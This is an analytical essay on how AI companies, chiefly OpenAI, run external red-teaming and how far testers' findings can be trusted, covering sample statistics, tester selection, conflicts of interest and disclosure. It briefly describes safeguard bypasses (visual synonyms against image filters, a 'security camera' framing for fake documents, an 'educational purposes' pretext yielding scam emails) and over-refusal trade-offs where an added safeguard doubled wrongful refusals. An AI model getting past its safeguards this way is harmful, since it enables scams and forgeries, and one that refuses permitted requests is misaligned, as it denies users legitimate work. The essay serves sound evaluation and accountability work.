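Sap also tested GPT-4 and thought OpenAI had done a "pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. He still found that the model's portrayals of different genders reflected social disparities, and that OpenAI had made some politically loaded choices to counter this. A tester may need to compare many answers to notice such disparities, whereas a slur can be recognised in a single answer.

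Roya Pakzad asked GPT-4 about gender, race and religion, with particular attention to head coverings. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions.

**Differences between languages.** Pakzad tested GPT-4 in both Farsi and English and found that it made things up more often in Farsi. Many red-teaming results lack this kind of built-in comparison, but Murgia doesn't report how many questions Pakzad asked or how big the gap was. Translation may also have affected the result. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that some of OpenAI's translations of a standard exam lost subtle information, which could lower the scores. Such losses wouldn't easily explain invented names, but anyone repeating Pakzad's test should have a fluent speaker check that the questions match.

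**Security.** Kahn tested whether GPT-4 could help with disinformation, hacking, and poisoning the data that military systems rely on. She told Murgia she hadn't expected such a detailed guide when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. But overall, she said in Gaulkin's article, "I didn't think it was that scary". She considered GPT-4 one more tool for existing malicious actors, and found its detailed, procedural answers only "a little bit novel". Other security testers disagreed with one another about how safe the model was, though Kahn and others saw its answers become considerably safer during testing.

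**Hate and self-harm.** Paul Röttger was a doctoral student at Oxford and co-founder of Rewire, a company with a tool for detecting toxic content. Interviewed for *The risk surface is massive* (Smith, 2023), he described a cycle in which he asked GPT-4 for harmful content, such as extremist propaganda, and told OpenAI when the model complied. OpenAI then worked on the problem, and when he later tried the same prompt, the model refused.

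Repeating a prompt after a fix is a weak test on its own, because the developer may have fixed that wording without fixing the underlying problem. It would be more convincing to withhold some similar prompts from the developer and try them after the fix. Röttger also pointed to content that is "awful but lawful", where it's hard to say what counts as a failure. More testing can't settle that, because the disagreement is about what the model should do.

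### What a small sample can support

According to WIRED, one DALL-E 2 tester asked eight times for pictures of men described in negative terms, such as an angry man or a man in a prison cell, and got men of colour every time. It is unclear how much this result shows.

If the eight attempts were a random sample of all the requests of this kind that people might make, the chance of eight out of eight would be *p*⁸, where *p* is the true rate. At a true rate of 63 percent, that chance is about 2.5 percent, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. The tester could therefore conclude that the true rate is probably at least 63 percent, but not that it is 100 percent.

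A run without failures works in the same way. If a model produces harmful output at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* random trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same cut-off gives these limits:

| Result | Calculation | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.63 | 63% or more |
| 0 of 39 | 1 − 0.025^(1/39) ≈ 0.09 | Up to about 9% |
| 0 of 300 | 1 − 0.025^(1/300) ≈ 0.012 | Up to about 1.2% |

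Even if 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. At two minutes each, those trials would take 10 hours, as long as Kahn spent with GPT-4 in total. A 1 percent rate isn't reassuring for a popular product, since it would mean 10,000 harmful outputs for every million requests of that kind.

The 39 comes from a real case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes an automated test in which the older image system showed users forbidden extremist pictures for 2.56 percent of prompts and the new one for 0.00 percent. The card gives only percentages, but they fit a set of as few as 39 prompts, in which case the two systems differed by one picture. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. It also warns that it designed the prompts to cause violations, so the rates don't represent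 ordinary use.

#### Why hand-picked prompts weaken the result

Red-teamers don't choose prompts at random, because their job is to find faults. The DALL-E 2 tester may have picked requests that already seemed likely to produce biased pictures, or tried many kinds of request and mentioned the most striking one. The eight attempts may also have been variations on one or two ideas, in which case they provide less evidence than eight unrelated requests would. The 63 percent figure has no clear meaning because it doesn't describe a defined set of requests.

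The finding that DALL-E 2 could do this repeatedly still stands. Eight requests for "a man", with nothing negative added, would have strengthened it by directly checking what the system usually draws. Eight men of colour in a row probably doesn't just reflect its usual output, because OpenAI found that DALL-E 3, like DALL-E 2, tended by default to draw people who looked white.

Hand-picking prompts undermines a clean result even more, because 300 failed attacks show only that those 300 didn't work. Someone who wants to misuse a model won't choose prompts at random either, and needs only one that works. Difficult prompts can also make a system look much worse than it is for ordinary users. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI came closer to measuring ordinary use by analysing more than 100,000 requests from an early trial, and found that fewer than 2.6 percent of the resulting pictures contained public figures.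 But those requests came from a small group of early users, who may not have behaved like the general public.

Published examples go through another round of selection. OpenAI describes the examples in the GPT-4 card as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns, and says that one example can't show how widely a problem varies. Readers can see from these examples what a failure looks like, but not how often it happens.

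An academic with 10 hours can do better with little extra effort. She could write 50 prompts before she sees the model, pair each with a neutral version, run them all the same number of times and report every result. That would give her a failure rate for a set of prompts that others can inspect. She could spend the rest of her time exploring freely, which is still the best way to find something nobody expected, and report those findings separately.

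### The biases OpenAI admits in its choice of testers

The testers are also a selected sample. The GPT-4 group tilted towards English-speaking Western countries and towards risks that academics and AI firms already worried about. OpenAI admits in the GPT-4 card that the group also leaned towards people with a lot of higher education or industry experience. It thinks its selection probably affected how testers interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour.

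This fairly candid list matters for more than the choice of topics. Testers who share a background may miss the same things and give similar severity ratings for the same reasons, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Gollo, the Nairobi lawyer, told Murgia that at one point GPT-4 "acted like a white person talking to me". A tester in London might not have noticed anything odd in the same answer.

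Hiring more academics of the same kind would add testing hours without removing the bias. The bias would also remain if a neutral body chose testers by the same criteria, so it is separate from any conflict of interest that arises because the company chooses the testers.

### Signs of a poor test

Without a baseline, it's hard to know how much danger a model's answer adds. Kahn rightly tried to judge whether GPT-4 was much more dangerous than Google, but Gaulkin reports that nobody rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the model could change what information people seeking such weapons can get, especially compared with traditional search tools. That may well be true, but OpenAI relied on expert judgement rather than a measured difference.

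A proper study would give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, written for the US standards agency, says that high-quality studies with human participants are expensive because they require pay, software and security. A small consultancy project can't meet that standard, but the tester can at least put the same questions to a search engine or an older model for comparison.

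A second warning sign is that the findings name no model version or an outdated one. OpenAI later changed DALL-E 2 so that requests for a firefighter, for example, would produce a more diverse range of people. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times more likely to say its pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That figure comes from the company's own evaluation, but any such large change means that findings from the spring no longer describe the product. They remain valid for the earlier version, provided the tester recorded which version it was.

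Too little time is a problem mainly when a test finds nothing, because ten hours can be enough to discover a serious fault but not to justify a claim that a model has none. Kahn thought the GPT-4 work was worthwhile as an exploratory exercise and not much more. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, another GPT-4 tester, pointed out to Murgia that even a long test before release has limits, because systems behave differently once people use them in a real environment.

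Readers should also be wary if the company alone set the scope. OpenAI asked GPT-4o's testers to explore new abilities and risks as well as attack known safeguards. A tester who gets a closed list of categories should ask to spend some of the hours, perhaps a quarter, testing outside it, and for a space on the form to record problems that fit no category.

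## From the testers' report to release and the public record

When a tester submits a finding, the company's staff first compare it with their rules for the model. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, they ask whether the output breaks an existing rule, is allowed, or calls for a new rule. If the rules allow the output and nobody changes them, the model has worked as intended and there is nothing to fix, even if an academic feels strongly that the output is harmful.

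### How a finding changes the model

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives one fairly complete example of how a tester's finding led to changes. A bioweapons expert who checked the model's pictures judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI then treated the model as highly capable in biology, wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and set another AI model to check every request and picture against it. OpenAI assembled 772 dangerous pictures to test this monitor. It reports that the monitor did about as well as its text monitor, but gives no figures for either.

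OpenAI reported in 2023 that red-teamers had found minimal risk of this sort in DALL-E 3, partly because its scientific pictures were wrong. A reassuring result like this can stop being true when the model improves.

Other findings call for a better filter rather than a new rule. OpenAI already banned sexual images when testers got past the defences of early DALL-E 3 versions with visual synonyms, which are harmless words for things that look like the banned content. The same trick had worked on DALL-E 2. A filter that checks only the prompt is weak against it, so OpenAI also built one that checks the generated image.

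OpenAI's scores for that second filter suggest that testing only on red-team examples can make a filter look better than it is. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing, the first version scored 98.4 on a set of pictures labelled as red-team material, but only 63.7 on pictures from early users. After OpenAI improved the training data, the scores rose to 98.8 and 85.1.

OpenAI also used testers' prompts to retrain GPT-4. OpenAI describes the method roughly like this. The model answers a prompt that asks for something harmful. A second copy of GPT-4 uses a human-written rubric to classify the answer as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (for example, an evasive one), a harmful answer, or a safe answer that isn't a refusal. The training then rewards the right kind of refusal. To stop the model from refusing everything, OpenAI had its models rewrite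 forbidden prompts into harmless ones that looked as similar as possible, and checked that GPT-4 would still answer those.

By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It is impossible to say how much the testers contributed to that drop, because most of the prompts used in the training behind it came from ordinary users who had consented.

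Some findings seem to end up as caveats. Pakzad found that GPT-4 made up more information in Farsi than in English. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it built and tested its safeguards mostly in English, from a US point of view, and hadn't tested them robustly in other languages. Her report may have prompted the footnote, or OpenAI may have known about the gap already.

#### Turning testers' prompts into automated tests

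OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator built into GPT-4o. The testers came from the Red Teaming Network and from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. After they finished, OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test, which it ran with and without one of its safeguards, the chat model's refusals.

| Safeguards switched on | Unsafe output | Acceptable requests refused |
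|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and pictures | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same filters plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The extra safeguard removed about a third of the remaining unsafe output and more than doubled the number of wrongful refusals. Testers can supply the prompts for such a test, but someone at the company has to decide how many harmless pictures to refuse in order to prevent one harmful one. Reasonable people could disagree about that decision.

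Once a tester's finding becomes an automated test, the company can check every new version for the same problem, even long after the tester has left. But the tester no longer judges the results. OpenAI used an automated grader to decide which outputs were unsafe, so a professor who objected to the original picture has no say in whether a similar picture from a later version passes.

### The release of DALL-E 2

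Testers sometimes advise on the release itself. With DALL-E 2, OpenAI clearly followed one piece of their advice and only partly followed another.

Vox reported that one of the red team's main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI adopted it, at first giving access to only about 400 people, a mix of employees, board members and hand-picked academics and creatives, and only for non-commercial purposes. With its earlier text model GPT-3, OpenAI had let selected companies build commercial products while scholars were still examining the model for bias. When Vox's reporter asked about this in 2021, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team said that perhaps the practice should change for future models. OpenAI may therefore have already been open to a restricted release when the testers suggested it, though their advice would still have helped anyone inside the company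 who wanted to go slowly.

Several testers advised OpenAI to release DALL-E 2 without the ability to produce faces at all, WIRED reported in 2022. One tester would speak to WIRED only anonymously, for fear of retribution, though that doesn't prove that OpenAI would have punished anyone. Marcelo Rinesi of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, who had also tested the system, had the impression that the exercise was meant to protect the company. Even if he was right, it could also have protected users, since a fix can do both.

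OpenAI defended the release. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias, so much of the work was telling users openly about the remaining limitations. He also argued that a limited release reveals problems nobody can predict. A spokesperson quoted in Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist, Shocking No One* pointed to the curated training data, the filters, the monitoring by people and software, and the small number of trusted users.

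These are decent arguments for a cautious release, but they don't explain why that release had to include faces. Vox's reporter made a similar point about learning from real use, which is a weaker reason to launch when the company already knows about the problem. Brundage also mentioned competition, which a red team can do little about. Some of OpenAI's researchers were excited to release the system because they could see others catching up.

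As a compromise, OpenAI let early users make realistic pictures of faces but asked them not to share the pictures and to flag anything problematic. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI believed the policy had been effective in limiting harm and would continue it while adding up to 1,000 users a week.

The evidence for that belief is thin because OpenAI's figures cover only violations of its content policy. Users had made more than 3 million pictures by then, and OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of those that people downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flags as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every picture, that would be at most 1,500 flags and about 450 confirmed violations. These numbers are very low, but a system that draws a man of colour whenever someone asks for a prisoner may not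 violate the policy, and the testers had complained about that sort of thing.

### What happened to faces and bias afterwards

When OpenAI made DALL-E 2's pictures of people more diverse later in 2022, it credited early users with flagging pictures that helped it design and evaluate the change. OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Researchers experimenting with DALL-E 2 noticed that it seemed to quietly add words such as "black" and "female" to their prompts, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder said in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* that she would rather have the change than get only pictures of white men.

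By the time of DALL-E 3, OpenAI was openly describing this kind of rewriting and its failures. In one example, a request for tiny potato kings produced an image of a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman standing among the potatoes. OpenAI also acknowledged that bias remained a problem with and without its fixes.

The 2025 image generator did somewhat better, though the improvement took three years. When OpenAI asked for pictures of one person with prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 79 percent of the people still looked male, down from 86 percent with DALL-E 3. The share who looked white fell from 90 to 67 percent.

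The figure for DALL-E 3 is a little odd, because OpenAI reported in 2023 that the model tended to draw people who looked white, young and *female*. Both findings could be correct, since the earlier one came largely from the requests of trial users, who presumably asked for different things. Testers who complain about bias and companies that say they have reduced it should both say which prompts they used.

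OpenAI first tightened its rules on faces and then relaxed them. In 2022 it started rejecting uploaded pictures with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and with DALL-E 3 it tried to prevent any pictures of public figures. In 2025 it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, because such pictures have educational, historical, satirical and political uses. It still refused to edit realistic pictures of children. The DALL-E 2 testers judged a system with far fewer safeguards, so their advice doesn't automatically apply to later systems. But the pictures had become much more convincing by 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI named deepfakes of real people as a risk of Images 2.0.

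### GPT-4 and the tester who went to the board

The GPT-4 testers were generally more positive about the process, and several saw the model become safer while they were still testing it.

OpenAI also consulted outside expert forecasters, who weren't red-teamers, about when to release GPT-4 and whether the launch would speed up a race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or making a quieter announcement would reduce that risk. OpenAI reported these predictions, along with the six months it had already spent on safety work, but released the model without the further wait and gave no reason alongside them. A forecast isn't a recommendation, and the forecasters weren't asked to weigh the downsides of a delay. Still, as with faces, OpenAI didn't take up the suggestion that would have been more burdensome for it.

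Nathan Labenz had a much less happy experience. He is a co-founder of Waymark, a company that makes video software, and not an academic. He told his story on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, in November 2023, the month OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

By his account, Labenz spent about two months testing GPT-4 almost full-time. The first version he saw would help with practically anything, and he could easily get round the safeguards in a later one. He became worried that OpenAI didn't have the model under control, and eventually approached a board member, who hadn't tried it. OpenAI then removed him from the project because, he said, he had discussed it with outsiders.

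OpenAI also has a case. It had given him confidential access to an unreleased product, and a company can hardly run a red team whose members discuss the work with anyone they like. He was also testing unfinished versions. But OpenAI largely agrees with him on the technical point. Its card includes tricks that still worked on the launch version, and it admits that the safeguards "remain brittle in some cases".

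Before starting, an academic who wants to avoid this situation could ask for the name of someone senior to the team running the tests with whom she may raise a serious concern. She could also ask whether the board counts as "outside", since Labenz's experience suggests that a tester shouldn't assume the answer.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That month the testing organisation METR said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

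The change is large compared with the six months of safety work before GPT-4, or the nearly four months that outsiders spent on GPT-4o in 2024, but it doesn't look like a steady decline. In 2026 the four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had more than a month. This is weak evidence about how much time a biologist or a labour economist would get, because it covers one model from one developer and the organisations were looking mainly for universal jailbreaks.

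A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. If each of the roughly 50 GPT-4 experts worked the 10 to 40 hours that Murgia's interviewees reported, they worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total. A full-time team of 13 to 50 people could work that many hours in a week.

Testers who have only a week can find problems, but they can't wait for a fix and try again, so only the company will know whether it fixed them. Röttger could check whether OpenAI had dealt with his prompts only because the company had time to work on them while he was still testing. Academics who teach are also more likely to drop out of a project that needs them full-time at a week's notice, which leaves the work to specialist firms.

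### Four system cards compared

OpenAI has considerably changed what it publishes about testers since 2023. In the table, "not stated" means OpenAI's description of the red-teaming doesn't mention the item.

| | GPT-4 (2023) | DALL-E 3 (2023) | GPT-4o image generation (2025) | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | More than 50 experts | Not stated | Not stated | No external red team described; one bioweapons expert |
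| Names | 41 | 16 | Not stated | None |
| Pay | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Version tested | Early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards | Several stages, through the API and ChatGPT | Not stated precisely | Standard and "thinking" modes, in automated tests |
| Unresolved findings | Some jailbreaks still worked at launch | Bias and stereotyped ideals of beauty | People in pictures still mostly male and white | Filters missed 3.9% or 12.5% of forbidden pictures, depending on the mode |
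| Participation isn't endorsement | Stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The public knows what the GPT-4 testers earned only because the testers told a journalist. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI promises the workers who labelled its training data a market wage and the right to refuse unpleasant tasks, but it makes no such promise to red-teamers in that passage.

When a developer names its testers, readers can check their fields and employers, look for papers they have written about the model, and ask them questions. Readers can also see which testers have worked for the developer before. Dan Kaszeta, Lauren Kahn and Ciel Qi appear on both the GPT-4 and the DALL-E 3 lists, and so, it seems, does Andrew Lohn, once as "Andrew J." and once as "Drew". Hannah Rose Kirk, also on the DALL-E 3 list, had tested DALL-E 2. So at least five of the 16 named DALL-E 3 testers had worked on an earlier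 OpenAI model. Returning testers bring experience, but they are less suited to finding what the previous group missed.

The GPT-4 list is incomplete, too. If OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts and named 41, at least ten are missing. They may have asked for privacy, or OpenAI may not have counted them as red-teamers.

#### The statement on endorsement

In both 2023 cards, OpenAI introduces the names with the same sentence, which says that taking part is "not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI" or of its policies. An academic should want this sentence because, without it, a company could print her name under a description of how safe its product is, and readers might assume she agreed.

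This wording gives readers very little information, however, because it applies equally to a tester who thought the model was ready, one who thought it should wait a year and one who never formed a view. Labenz is on the GPT-4 list with everyone else, and readers can't tell from it how his engagement ended. A company could give readers more information by asking its testers whether they would release the model, then publishing a count of their answers, even without names.

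The acknowledgements in the GPT-4 card don't show that the testers approved the text either. OpenAI thanks 14 people for comments on drafts, and only one of them, Sam Manning, is also on the list of testers. The other testers may have seen the passages about their own work, but that doesn't mean 41 experts checked the whole card.

### How to read a silence

A system card might not mention a problem because nobody looked for it, because someone looked and found nothing, because OpenAI fixed it, or because OpenAI left it out to avoid helping people misuse the model. Readers can sometimes work out which reason applies.

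It helps to check a system card's stated scope first. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 excludes the model's ability to handle images and any versions that customers retrain for their own purposes, so the lack of a warning about images there doesn't show whether the image features are safe.

It also helps to compare a card with the previous one. For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI published several tables on gender, race and skin tone and promised further work. The card for Images 2.0 has no section on bias and no figures for it. OpenAI may have rerun the tests and left out the results, reported them elsewhere, or stopped testing. The gap is striking because bias was the main complaint of the first people OpenAI invited to red-team an image model. A journalist or an academic could reasonably ask the company about it.

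Some problems that testers find are published without a reported fix. In the DALL-E 3 card, OpenAI reports that a tester asked for a birth certificate for Peter McPepperstein of Missouri, and that the current system refuses this request. It also reports that testers could get round refusals, or make a fake more believable, by asking for the grainy look of a security camera. OpenAI mentions no specific remedy for this, though it says elsewhere in the card that it is developing ways to flag realistic pictures for review. The trick therefore probably still worked at launch.

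A card can also leave out bad news through its choice of denominator. OpenAI reports that 99.2 percent of attempts to get a forbidden picture from Images 2.0 in its thinking mode ended safely. That figure counts all 6,944 pictures in the test, most of which broke no rule. The filters missed 58 of the 464 that did, or one in eight. The standard mode produced forbidden pictures far more often, but its filters missed only 27 of 685, about one in 25. The two modes are practically equal on the overall figure, which measures what reaches the user, but the thinking mode looks worse to a reader who cares about the filters.

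OpenAI published all of these numbers, so readers can do the division themselves, but it doesn't publish the testers' own reports.

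## Judging whether the arrangement distorts the findings

OpenAI doesn't publish its testers' reports, so outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what the company told the public. Instead, they have to work out how a conflict of interest could have changed a result and then look for signs that it did.

A company might choose testers who tend to agree with it. Testers might hold back because they want more work, or because they want to study the next model before anyone else. Or they might report everything they find, and the company might keep the worst of it private. Evidence that seems to point to one of these problems may have another explanation. A short list of faults, for example, may come from a timid tester, a safe model, or a contract that paid for only ten hours of testing.

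Incentives can also make a model look worse than it is. Feffer and colleagues describe evaluators with little time who kept producing the same kind of harm because it was easy. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report a similar problem among online workers Anthropic paid to attack its systems. To finish more tasks, some wrote one request for an insult and reused it with different words filled in. An academic who charges by the hour has little reason to pad her results like that, although a dramatic finding might bring her some attention.

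Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They point out that auditors and red-teamers mean different things by independence. An external auditor must have no conflict of interest with the organisation she audits. A red-teamer is supposed to help the organisation improve, so she needs "independence of mind", the ability to think without the organisation's influence.

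That weaker standard is fine for private advice. But if a company also cites a professor's work as a reason to trust its model, readers can reasonably hold her to the auditor's standard, even though she never agreed to be an auditor.

### Choosing agreeable testers

Companies make a good argument that outsiders reduce conflicts of interest because they have less to lose than employees. Feffer and colleagues, who criticize the practice, partly support this argument. They warn that an internal team might never recommend blocking a release, because its members have conflicting interests. They think external teams may be more willing to do so. They also cite a survey in which 98 percent of respondents agreed, at least somewhat, that leading AI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

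Outside testers would be even more independent if somebody other than the company chose them. Suppose 100 people are qualified to test a model and 40 of them would advise delaying its release. If the company picks 20 testers and only two of them come from those 40, the team will understate how many qualified people favor a delay, even if every tester gives honest advice.

Detecting bias in how a company chooses testers would require comparing the people it chose with the qualified people it passed over, and companies don't usually publish a list of those they passed over. The available evidence about OpenAI's early testers suggests that it didn't simply avoid critics. It invited Maarten Sap and Hannah Rose Kirk back to test later models after both had found stereotypes in DALL-E 2's pictures. Ahmad and colleagues also thank Michael Feffer and Borhane Blili-Hamelin, two of the practice's main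 critics, for comments on OpenAI's white paper. But these are only a few cases, and a tester whom a company quietly dropped would be much harder to find.

It is easier to show that the choice of testers shapes the results, even when no one intends it. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers concentrated on risks that were quick to attack, while experts explored different risks in more detail. Choosing chemists as testers will produce findings about chemistry. An artist interviewed by Singh and colleagues suggested looking around the room and asking who is missing, a question that readers of a system card can sensibly ask too.

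Some testers may also lack the skill to find faults. One interviewee complained that developers and their contractors recruited people with no expertise in AI or in testing, and asked why anyone should believe their results. The complaint is a little unfair to a doctor checking medical advice, who knows things about medicine that a security expert doesn't. But an unskilled tester can miss faults and report none, even if she is unbiased. A reader should therefore check whether a tester had the skill to find a fault before considering whether she would have reported it.

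According to Singh and colleagues, testers who know a system too well become complacent and look for familiar failures, though those who know too little about it don't know where to begin.

### Holding back to keep future work

Testers do skilled and sometimes distressing work, so it is fair to pay them. If companies didn't pay, only people who could afford to work for free would take part, and doctoral students would probably drop out before professors did. Payment alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a finding.

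Whether pay influences a tester probably depends on how much she needs the next contract. Singh and colleagues interviewed an academic they call Emma, who had red-teamed for several companies. She thought both sides benefited, and said each model taught her something she could use on the next. She said she didn't depend on the work for her livelihood, and that it was different for people who did, because the jobs are temporary and come without benefits.

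Displeasing the company could cost a testing firm far more than an individual academic. For example, if a harsh report lowered a professor's chance of getting two more $4,000 projects by ten percentage points, the average loss would be $800. That seems unlikely to make a professor hide the fact that a model gave out a recipe for a nerve agent. The same drop would cost a firm with $1 million of contracts at stake $100,000. Either might still be tempted to rate a doubtful case "medium" instead of "high", because nobody could call that choice dishonest.

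#### Testers who criticised the product

Companies can also point out that people they hired have criticised them in public. OpenAI had paid most of the GPT-4 testers who spoke to the Financial Times, and several of them described serious faults in the model under their own names.

Aviv Ovadya, an AI governance consultant whom OpenAI asked to test GPT-4, wrote in WIRED that red-teaming "alone is not enough". Tangermann reports in *GPT-4 Was Deeply Racist Before OpenAI Muzzled It* that Ovadya got both ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write scam emails and conspiracy propaganda on the first try by saying the request was for educational purposes. Ovadya also thought companies had few incentives to red-team, let alone to delay a release long enough to do it properly.

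This is evidence against the idea that testers under contract stay silent. It is weaker evidence about how much they hold back, because only those who speak up are visible. Most of the experts who tested GPT-4 have said little in public, perhaps because they had no complaints, no time or no permission. Ovadya's example also came from products that anyone could use, so he could give it without revealing anything confidential.

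#### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how such incentives work comes from factory audits in India. In the state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, much as a developer chooses and pays a red-teamer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed those terms.

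Their experiment covered 473 plants, which they divided at random. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary of the study, 240 plants kept the existing system and 233 got a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
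- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came close to the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit reports wrongly put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because such readings were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The plants then cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

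Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors across the two systems. This suggests that hiring people of good character would not be enough to solve the problem, because the same auditors were more truthful when their terms were better.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, and there are good reasons to expect a weaker effect among academic red-teamers.

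One reason is that honest auditing didn't pay in Gujarat. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (then roughly $200 to $300), which was less than the measurements cost, and auditors apparently skipped some of them. A red-teamer who earns $100 an hour doesn't lose money by doing the job properly.

The clients also want different things. A plant in Gujarat wanted a clean report because the regulator could cut off its electricity. A developer usually wants its testers to find faults before its customers do, and it can read about those faults in private. This gives testers a good reason to report faults frankly to the developer, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to disclose them to anyone else.

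The comparison with auditors is closer when a developer shows the results to a regulator. Singh and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose what they do about adversarial testing. The comparison is also closer for specialist firms that depend on repeat business. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit-rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. An academic with one small contract and a salary from elsewhere probably has much less incentive to please the client than the auditors had. But a university post doesn't remove that incentive, particularly if the academic has started to count on the extra income.

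### Staying on good terms to get early access

Early access to the next model may matter a great deal to an academic who doesn't care about the fee. This head start, which Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners", may be unfair to her rivals, but it doesn't make her findings false.

An academic's work becomes less reliable if she drops a question that would annoy the company, or softens a conclusion because she hopes to be invited back. A first paper on an important model could help a young researcher get a permanent job, so the prospect of publishing one could easily put more pressure on her than a fee of a few thousand dollars.

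This kind of restraint is very hard to see from outside. A reader could compare what a researcher writes about developers that give her early access with what she writes about those that don't. If she is consistently gentler with the first group, that is a reason to look more closely, though the explanation might be that those developers make safer models. Her choice of topics might be more revealing than her tone. It would be odd, for example, if someone known for work on bias tested a model for bias and then published only on other subjects.

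In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared the technology industry's broader funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Among computer scientists at four leading universities, more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

Their figure measures how common such ties are, not whether they change anyone's conclusions. A grant is a much bigger tie than a short consultancy, because it can support students and a laboratory for years. The finding is still useful for judging a red-teamer, since her testing fee may be the smallest of her links to the company. If the same developer funds her doctoral students, a reader should worry more about that funding than about the fee.

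#### Academics at Meta

A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election comes closer to showing how access affects research when the company doesn't pay the researchers. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics who took no money from the company for the work. The academics who led the project had the final say over the papers' content, but Meta's staff handled the users' data.

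Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent reporter. In *Independence by permission* (Science, 2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't think the arrangement should be a model for future work. The academics were independent only to the extent that Meta allowed. They depended on the company to tell them what data existed and how its systems worked, so there were questions they couldn't have known to ask.

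The Meta academics had better terms than most red-teamers, who usually can't count on having the final say over anything. If the Meta academics were still too dependent on the company, a red-teamer won't become independent just by declining the fee. But a red-teamer needs less from the company in some respects. She can see a harmful answer on her own screen, whereas a researcher studying how a news feed affects millions of users has to rely on the company's data. The Meta case is therefore more relevant when a red-teamer is explaining why a model fails, or how often, than when she is showing that it can fail.

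Wagner's account is also one person's assessment of one project. He could watch how people worked together, but he couldn't rerun the study with a fully independent team and compare the results.

### Company control of publication

Companies have a strong case for keeping some findings secret, because publishing them can help people misuse a model and can also make the testing less rigorous. Singh and colleagues warn that if companies had to publish everything, some might run easier tests or fewer of them. They cite organisations in other fields that took certain machines offline before a security test to avoid embarrassing results.

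These reasons justify withholding a working attack but not much else. Feffer and colleagues think that companies could safely publish what their red-teaming cost, and that reports should name important risks that the testers knowingly didn't examine. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were public in only three of the six cases they studied. In one of those, Anthropic released a complete set of 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models with them. This shows that full publication is sometimes possible, though other sets may not be safe to release, since instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous than a list of insults.

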